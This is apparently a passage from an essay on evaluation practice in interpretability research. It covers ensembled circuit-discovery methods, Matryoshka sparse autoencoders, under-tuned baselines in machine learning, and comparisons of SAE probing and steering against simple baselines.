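The two leading entries in the circuit track each combined several changes. In *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task*, Mondorf, Wang and colleagues tested two ways of combining existing methods. Parallel ensembling averages the importance scores that three versions of edge attribution patching give each connection. Sequential ensembling uses the scores from a fast method as the starting point for a slower, more precise one. Their hybrid, which led on CPR, averages the results of all four methods.

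The team entered each form of ensembling separately, so the results work as a rough ablation, and the most useful form varies. For indirect object identification in Qwen-2.5, parallel ensembling alone matched the hybrid, but in GPT-2 Small, sequential ensembling came closer to it.

Averaging has a well-known statistical rationale. If three estimates have errors of variance $\sigma^2$ and every pair of errors has correlation $\rho$, the error of their average has variance

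$$\frac{\sigma^2(1 + 2\rho)}{3}$$

Averaging the three methods' estimates would cut the variance to a third if their errors were unrelated, but wouldn't change it if the errors were identical. Averaging should therefore help most when the methods make different mistakes, which researchers could check in GPT-2 Small by measuring each connection's effect exactly. This prediction also depends on the estimates being about equally good. On the multiple-choice task in Qwen-2.5, two of the methods did much worse than the third, and the average also did worse than the third.

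The other leading entry, which did well on CMD, also made three changes. It filtered out connections with unstable signs, reserved a fixed share of the circuit for connections that help the right answer, and replaced the usual step-by-step choice of connections with an optimisation over the whole circuit. The organisers report one score for all three changes together. Arad and colleagues suggest that the first two may stop a circuit from relying on strong but erratic components, and call for finer comparisons to establish when and why each method succeeds.

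BlackboxNLP's *Shared Task* page limited each team's technical report to four pages, excluding references, which leaves little room for testing three changes in every combination. A workshop competition is a reasonable place to report that something works before anyone knows why, as long as researchers explain it in later papers.

### A gain with a predicted cause

Matryoshka SAEs are a counterexample to the complaint that gains are reported without a reason, because they were designed to address a diagnosed problem, feature absorption. For example, a latent for "starts with S" may fail to activate on "short" because the latent for "short" already encodes that feature.

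The nested dictionaries of a Matryoshka SAE make absorption costly. If $M$ is the set of dictionary sizes, and the superscript $(m)$ means that only the first $m$ latents are available, the reconstruction part of the loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{m \in M} \left\lVert x - \left(W_D^{(m)} h^{(m)} + b_D\right) \right\rVert_2^2$$

Suppose "starts with S" is among the first 4,000 latents and "short" is further down the list. If the general latent stays off for the word "short", the full dictionary loses nothing, because the specific latent also encodes the first letter. But the 4,000-latent dictionary doesn't contain the specific latent, so the general latent has to stay on. Otherwise, the smaller dictionary's reconstruction would lack the first letter and its error would go up.

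Besides a higher score, this explanation predicts that absorption should fall and that the advantage should grow with dictionary size, since a larger dictionary has more specific latents that could absorb the general ones. It also predicts that reconstruction should get slightly worse, because training optimizes reconstruction from the small dictionaries as well as the full one. Karvonen and colleagues' SAEBench results on Gemma-2-2B match all three predictions. Their Matryoshka and BatchTopK SAEs use the same rule to keep latents inactive, so comparing the two is close to an ablation of the nested losses.

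The explanation is incomplete. Nesting gives no protection when the general and the specific latent fall within the same step of the nesting, because every dictionary then contains either both or neither. The explanation also doesn't account for the changed pattern on Pythia-160M. It supports nesting in general but offers little guidance on the details. In Chanin's audit, the number of inner dictionaries sampled at each step affected most metrics less than the training seed did.

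The nested losses also have a cost that follows from the same mechanism. A small dictionary has no room for many features, and when a missing feature tends to accompany one that it does have, it can reduce its error by mixing the two. Take a latent that is on exactly when feature 1 is present, and suppose no latent is available for feature 2. Let feature 2 be present a fraction $p$ of the time when feature 1 is present, and a fraction $q$ of the time when it is not. If both features have strength 1, the direction that minimises the squared error is

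$$w = d_1 + (p - q)\,d_2$$

If the features are independent, $p = q$ and the latent contains none of feature 2. With $p = 0.5$ and $q = 0.1$, it contains 0.4 of feature 2. SAE researchers call this feature hedging. Any SAE with too few latents is prone to it, but a Matryoshka SAE includes small dictionaries by design, so its most general latents can mix in other features however large the full dictionary is.

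## Gains that vanish against tuned baselines

Sometimes a new method outscores an older one because researchers tuned it more carefully. Most machine learning methods have hyperparameters, settings such as the learning rate that researchers choose before training. Researchers try many combinations while developing a new method. If they then run the older method with its default settings, or copy its score from an earlier paper, part of the gain comes from the extra search. Comparing the new method with a tuned baseline, an older method given an equally thorough search, removes that part.

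Omitting the relevant baseline is a different mistake from undertuning it. Researchers can tune ten elaborate methods perfectly and never test the simple one that most people would use instead, and more tuning won't fix that comparison. The dispute over sparse autoencoders (SAEs) involves both mistakes, which have not always favored SAEs.

### Old methods that caught up

*On the State of the Art of Evaluation in Neural Language Models* (Melis, Dyer and Blunsom, 2017) compared three designs for networks that predict text. One, the long short-term memory network (LSTM), dates from 1997. The other two, the recurrent highway network and NAS (a design produced by automated search), were new and had better published scores. An automatic tuner searched six or seven hyperparameters for each design, and took about 1,500 trials to find the best LSTM. The table gives perplexities on the Penn Treebank,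 a standard collection of text, for networks with 24 to 28 million parameters. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely words the model is choosing between, so lower is better.

| Design | Best published score | After tuning |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 69.0 | 58.3 |
| Recurrent highway network | 65.4 | 62.2 |
| NAS | 64.0 | 59.7 |

After tuning, the LSTM, the oldest design, went from last to first. Its perplexity fell by 10.7 points, while the recurrent highway network's fell by only 3.2, probably because its inventors had already tuned it extensively. A separate team reached a perplexity of 57.3 with an LSTM of about the same size, so the result doesn't depend on one group's tuner.

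Tuning on the wrong dataset can change a model's score more than the choice of design does. On WikiText-2, a similar dataset, a one-layer LSTM scored 76.3 with settings tuned for the Penn Treebank and 65.9 with settings tuned for WikiText-2. The gap between the best and worst of the three designs was slightly smaller.

Metric learning trains a network to place images of the same thing close together, which is useful for image search. Papers often reported improvements of more than 100 per cent over the contrastive loss, a training objective from 2006. *A Metric Learning Reality Check* (Musgrave, Belongie and Lim, 2020) found much smaller gains after re-running 14 methods, using 50 rounds of automated search to find the best settings for each and then training it ten times at those settings. On a dataset of bird photographs, the contrastive loss scored 26.5 out of 100 and the best newer method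 scored 26.7. On the other two datasets, the best newer methods led by about 3 points, which was a 13 per cent improvement on one and 7 per cent on the other.

Some of the low scores for the old method seem to come from a 2016 paper whose code compared only N/2 pairs of images in a training batch of N images. For a batch of 32, that would be 16 of the 496 possible pairs. Later papers copied the scores instead of running the method again. Another widely cited paper compared its method, built on a newer image network, with competitors built on an older one. Before any training on the bird photographs, the newer network scored 48.7 on a standard accuracy measure and the older one scored 41.1.

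Research on recommender systems had the same problem on a larger scale. In *Are We Really Making Much Progress?*, Ferrari Dacrema, Cremonesi and Jannach (2019) could reproduce the results of only seven of 18 conference papers that proposed neural networks for recommending items. They then tuned several simple methods, such as recommending items similar to those a user has already chosen, by testing 35 configurations of each. Six of the seven neural networks failed to beat the simple methods consistently. On one dataset, recommending the most popular items to everybody put the right item in the top five 54 per cent of the time, compared with 42 per cent for one of these six networks. The seventh network clearly beat the simple methods but did not consistently beat a well-tuned linear model from 2011.

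Ferrari Dacrema and colleagues call this "phantom progress" and say it persists because, once a paper has reported that a neural network beats weak baselines, later papers treat that network as the method to beat and drop the simple ones. Their own experiments kept the neural networks' published settings rather than re-tuning them, but the networks' inventors had chosen those settings for the same datasets. A larger follow-up, *A Troubling Analysis of Reproducibility and Progress in Recommender Systems Research* (Ferrari Dacrema, Boglio and colleagues, 2019), concludes that simple methods can outperform 11 of 12 reproducible neural ones.

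### How much searching a score cost

Few papers let a reader check whether the new method and the baseline had the same tuning budget. In *Show Your Work*, Dodge, Gururangan and colleagues (2019) found that only 10 per cent of 50 papers from a 2018 NLP conference reported how many hyperparameter settings the researchers had tried. Dodge and colleagues propose reporting the expected best score as a function of the tuning budget, which requires no extra experiments.

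Suppose a researcher tries $N$ randomly chosen settings and records a validation score for each, meaning a score on data set aside for choosing between settings. The expected best score for someone who can afford only $n$ trials is approximately

$$\hat{\mathbb{E}}[V_n^*] = \sum_v v\left(\hat{P}(V \le v)^n - \hat{P}(V < v)^n\right)$$

$\hat{P}(V \le v)$ is the share of the $N$ trials that scored $v$ or less. Its $n$th power is the probability that all of $n$ random trials score $v$ or less, so the bracket is the probability that the best of them scores exactly $v$.

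As an invented example, let four trials of an old method score 70, 71, 72 and 73, and four trials of a new method score 60, 64, 70 and 78. With $n = 2$, the probabilities that the best trial is the lowest, second, third or highest of the four are 1/16, 3/16, 5/16 and 7/16. For the new method, the expected best score is

$$\frac{60 \times 1 + 64 \times 3 + 70 \times 5 + 78 \times 7}{16} \approx 71.8$$

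| Trials | Old method | New method |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 71.5 | 68.0 |
| 2 | 72.1 | 71.8 |
| 3 | 72.4 | 73.8 |
| 4 | 72.6 | 75.1 |

A paper that reported only the best scores would show the new method ahead, 78 to 73, but someone with time for only one trial should use the old one.

Tang, Lee and colleagues (2020), in *Showing Your Work Doesn't Always Work*, proved that this estimate is biased and tends to be too low, and that an unbiased alternative exists. The formula is biased because it can count the same trial twice. Averaging over the six distinct pairs of trials gives 72.3 for the old method and 73.0 for the new one, so in this example the bias changes which method leads with two trials.

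Real comparisons also depend on the tuning budget. When Dodge and colleagues classified the sentiment of sentences, logistic regression on word counts had the higher expected score for up to about ten trials, and a neural network had the higher score with more. Giving both methods the same number of trials isn't necessarily fair, though, because a trial of the neural network took 39 seconds on a graphics card, while one of logistic regression took less than 2 seconds on an ordinary processor. Researchers also know from experience which settings suit an old method, and nobody can convert that knowledge into a number of trials.

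When the winning method had the larger tuning budget, the budget may be the reason it won. This problem does not arise when the winner had the smaller budget, because tuning it more would not change the conclusion.

### The competitors in SAEBench and MIB

SAEBench's rankings avoid the problem of copied scores, because Karvonen and colleagues trained all the SAEs themselves. However, a ranking that only compares SAEs with each other cannot show whether a researcher should use one at all.

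The closest thing to an outside baseline in SAEBench's probing metric is a probe on a single entry of the activation vector, which scores 0.65. Comparing against this probe is a reasonable way to test whether one latent is easier to read than one unit of the model. But people who want to detect a concept would train an ordinary probe on the whole vector, so that is the relevant baseline for them.

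SAEBench also includes unlearning, a task on which SAEs had already been outperformed. Farrell, Lau and Conmy, who worked on the benchmark's unlearning metric, found in 2024 that manipulating SAE latents removed hazardous biology knowledge less effectively than other methods, as Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) point out in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* Keeping the task is defensible because it can still separate better SAEs from worse ones, but a higher unlearning score doesn't mean that SAEs have become a good way to remove knowledge.

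MIB does include the relevant competitors. Mueller and colleagues conclude from its causal variable track that SAE features are no better than the plain dimensions of the hidden vector. Both do worse than DAS, which two competition entries have since beaten. The comparison between features and dimensions is one of the fairer tests of SAEs because the same kind of learned mask selects both, although another dictionary or a longer search for the mask's settings might give a different result.

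### Probes with and without an SAE

Kantamneni and colleagues made a comparison that is missing from SAEBench. They collected 113 yes-or-no datasets for tasks such as recognising front-page headlines or ungrammatical sentences. They trained probes on activations from Gemma-2-9B and repeated the main tests on Llama-3.1-8B. The baseline probes were of five kinds, from logistic regression to small neural networks, with ten hyperparameter settings each. The SAE probes used logistic regression on the 16 or 128 latents that differed most between the two classes.

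Kantamneni and colleagues imitated a practitioner who picks whichever probe does best on validation data, then uses it on the test data. Picking the best SAE probe by its test score would have given SAEs an unfair advantage. They ran this procedure once with SAE probes among the options and once without. If SAEs are useful, having them available should improve the average test result.

With plenty of balanced data, an imaginary practitioner who could choose an SAE probe did so for 14 of 113 datasets, and the average result became slightly worse. This was not very surprising, because an SAE's latents contain no information that the activation vector lacks. Kantamneni and colleagues expected SAEs to help when data is scarce or imbalanced, because a ready-made set of concepts might guide the probe to the right answer. They varied the number of training examples from 2 to 1,024 and the share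 of positive examples from 5 to 95 per cent, and found no meaningful benefit at any value.

The researchers compared an SAE probe directly with logistic regression in two further tests, one with wrong training labels and one with test data of a different kind from the training data. The SAE probe again did no better on average, and it often did worse on the shifted data. For example, a single latent scored 0.99 at recognising the phrase "living room" in English, but it did not activate when the researchers translated the texts into French, and its score fell to 0.64, where guessing gives 0.5.

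The baselines had more kinds of probe to choose from, which may have favored them, whereas the usual imbalance favors the new method. But SAE probes also did worse on average than logistic regression alone. Kantamneni and colleagues chose which SAEs to use by looking at test scores, which can only have helped the SAE probes.

Kantamneni and colleagues attribute an earlier, more favourable result to a weak baseline. Bricken and colleagues had reported in 2024 that SAE probes slightly outperformed ordinary ones. Their SAE probes combined information from every token of a text. When Kantamneni and colleagues did the same, the share of datasets on which SAEs won rose from 2.2 to 19.6 per cent, but the ordinary probes still read only the last token. When the comparison also included an ordinary probe that learns which tokens to read, the SAEs' share fell to 8.7 per cent.

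The study is also relevant to SAEBench's rankings. Kantamneni and colleagues compared probes built on SAEs of eight architectures from SAEBench's collection. After a year of improvements in SAE design, newer architectures were only slightly better for this practical use, and the trend was not statistically significant.

SAEs have outperformed other methods in some outside comparisons. Kantamneni and colleagues mention one in which, when labelled data was scarce, turning off SAE latents worked better than other methods at stopping a model from writing regular expressions (search patterns for text). They note that each positive result concerned a single example, and they concede that probing is only a proxy for usefulness.

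Google DeepMind's interpretability team reached a similar conclusion in 2025. In an update that *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* cites, the team reported negative results for SAEs on practical tasks and deprioritized SAE research. Seven of the update's eight authors had helped build Gemma Scope, so inexperience with SAEs probably doesn't explain the results. Two of them also worked on the probing study, so the two results are not fully independent.

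### Steering a model towards a concept

People also use SAEs for steering, which means changing a model's activations as it writes so that the text takes on a chosen concept. Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AxBench*, compared steering methods on 500 concepts, using two layers each of Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. A language model rated each text 0, 1 or 2 for how well it included the concept ($c$), followed the user's instruction ($i$) and read as fluent English ($f$). The score is the harmonic mean:

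$$\frac{3}{1/c + 1/i + 1/f}$$

Ratings of 2, 1 and 2 give a score of 1.5, and a zero on any of the three makes the score zero. AxBench also tests how well each method detects the concept in a text, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The table gives averages over the four layers.

| Method | Detection | Steering |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting (asking for the concept in words) | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA (training a small set of added weights) | not tested | 0.615 |
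| ReFT-r1 (one direction trained to detect and steer) | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| SAE, latent chosen by its description | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE, latent chosen with labelled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Ordinary linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |

Difference in means is a very simple method. It takes the average activation vector of texts with the concept, subtracts the average for texts without it, and adds the result to the model's activations. It beat the SAE in 59 per cent of comparisons, counting ties as half. But SAEs steered better than the ordinary probe, another simple baseline.

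In the two SAE rows, choosing the latent with labelled examples instead of its published description raised the detection score from 0.695 to 0.917. This suggests that SAEs did badly because, in most cases, the dictionary contained a suitable latent but the description pointed to the wrong one. Kantamneni and colleagues found a latent that detected Italian subjects almost perfectly but was described as "names of researchers and scientific authors". A researcher who used it to steer towards scientific authors would probably get text about Italy and a concept rating of zero. Wu and colleagues agree that poor descriptions account for at least part of the SAEs' low scores. Even 0.917, though, is barely better than the 0.914 scored by a classifier that only counts words.

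Prompting belongs in the comparison when the goal of steering is only to get a certain output, such as a poem about baseball, because asking for the poem is the better method. But a researcher who steers with a latent to check what it does can't learn that from a prompt, so prompting's higher score doesn't matter for that purpose.

### When the SAE is the under-tuned method

Soon afterwards, Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, argued that AxBench had used the wrong latents. Some latents mainly respond to patterns in the input, while others mainly influence what the model writes next, and few do both. One latent was active on the word "primary", but turning it up made the model repeat "school" over and over. Another was a poor detector but made the model write naturally about hair.

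Their test for a useful latent needs no labelled data. They multiply the latent's direction by the model's output weights to find the words it should make more likely. They then turn the latent up strongly while the model continues a neutral phrase, "In my experience,", and measure how much more likely those words become. The table gives steering scores on Gemma-2-9B before and after they discarded latents that did badly on this test.

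| Method | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| SAE, as AxBench reported it | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| SAE, no latents discarded | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| SAE, strictest filter | 0.546 | 0.470 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.630 | 0.401 |
| LoRA | 0.602 | 0.580 |
| Prompting | 1.075 | 1.072 |

Arad, Mueller and Belinkov describe this as a two- to threefold improvement, but the filter explains only part of it. At layer 31, three quarters of the gain was present before they filtered out any latents, presumably because the two teams applied the latents differently. This supports the general complaint that AxBench under-tuned the SAE, but not the specific claim that the lack of filtering was to blame.

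The filter also makes the comparison uneven, because the SAE's average leaves out concepts whose latents failed the test, while the other methods' scores come from AxBench and cover all 500. The filter doesn't help someone who wants to steer towards a discarded concept. A fair comparison would score LoRA and ReFT-r1 on only the concepts that passed.

Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, replaced the descriptions instead. They took posts from 11 Stack Exchange forums, where users tag their questions with subjects such as "baseball", and looked for latents whose activity matched a tag. They kept up to 50 latent-tag pairs per forum. With these labels, SAE steering on several forums came close to the score AxBench reported for LoRA but stayed below prompting. Dropping the test that Arad, Mueller and Belinkov introduced made only a modest difference, which suggests that accurate labels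 can provide much of the same benefit.

The SAE's near-equality with LoRA's old score is still weak evidence that the two would perform equally under the same conditions. Prompting also scored higher with the new labels, probably because the tags are simpler than AxBench's concepts, and LoRA might have improved too if Jørgensen and Hansen had rerun it. They also chose each latent's steering strength using 15 instructions at a time, where AxBench used five. LoReFT, a related fine-tuning method, outscored LoRA in AxBench, averaging 0.741 to LoRA's 0.615.

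SAE steering may improve further. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) reports that choosing latents by their statistical scores alone gives worse steering than necessary. Latents that point in nearly the same direction as an ordinary probe tend to steer about equally well, so including them could help when an SAE has split one concept among several latents. But this approach, like the one using Stack Exchange labels, needs labelled data, so it gives up the main practical advantage of SAEs over supervised methods, which is not having to collect examples of each concept first.

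### Concepts nobody has labelled

A defender of SAEs can reply that all these comparisons test the wrong thing. Anyone with a concept in mind can label examples of it and train a probe, but an SAE might reveal concepts that nobody thought to look for. Wu and colleagues accept that their supervised methods require each concept to be specified in advance and that SAEs do not. No labelled dataset can test this advantage directly, because somebody had to think of the labels.

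AxBench even depends to some extent on SAEs for its concepts. Its 500 concepts come from descriptions of SAE latents, and Wu and colleagues also trained supervised directions for all roughly 16,000 concepts on one such list. The supervised methods therefore learned to detect and steer towards concepts that had been found with SAEs. A language model could perhaps have written an equally good list without an SAE, but AxBench does not test that.

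The best evidence on discovery comes from two accidental finds by Kantamneni and colleagues. In a well-known collection of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences, one latent often failed to match the labels, and in many of those cases the labels were wrong. A majority vote of three language models differed from a quarter of the labels. In a collection of human and machine-written texts, a latent that responded to punctuation led the researchers to notice that the machine-written texts more often ended with a full stop, so a probe could tell the two kinds of text apart by punctuation alone.

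Kantamneni and colleagues then found both problems with logistic regression, so an SAE was not necessary. But they had first found them with an SAE, so they already knew what to look for when they tried the simpler method. Logistic regression also gives only one direction for each dataset, while an SAE gives many latents to inspect, most of which already have written descriptions.

Some of those latents are false leads. For example, the best single latent for recognising headlines from Barack Obama's presidency responded to strings of numbers. Automated judges also rate many latents as interpretable in SAEs with partly frozen random weights, so a long list of plausible descriptions is not evidence that an SAE has discovered anything. A better test would be to hide faults in several models or datasets and give two teams the same number of hours to find them, one with an SAE and one with ordinary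 tools such as clustering, simple probes and reading the examples.
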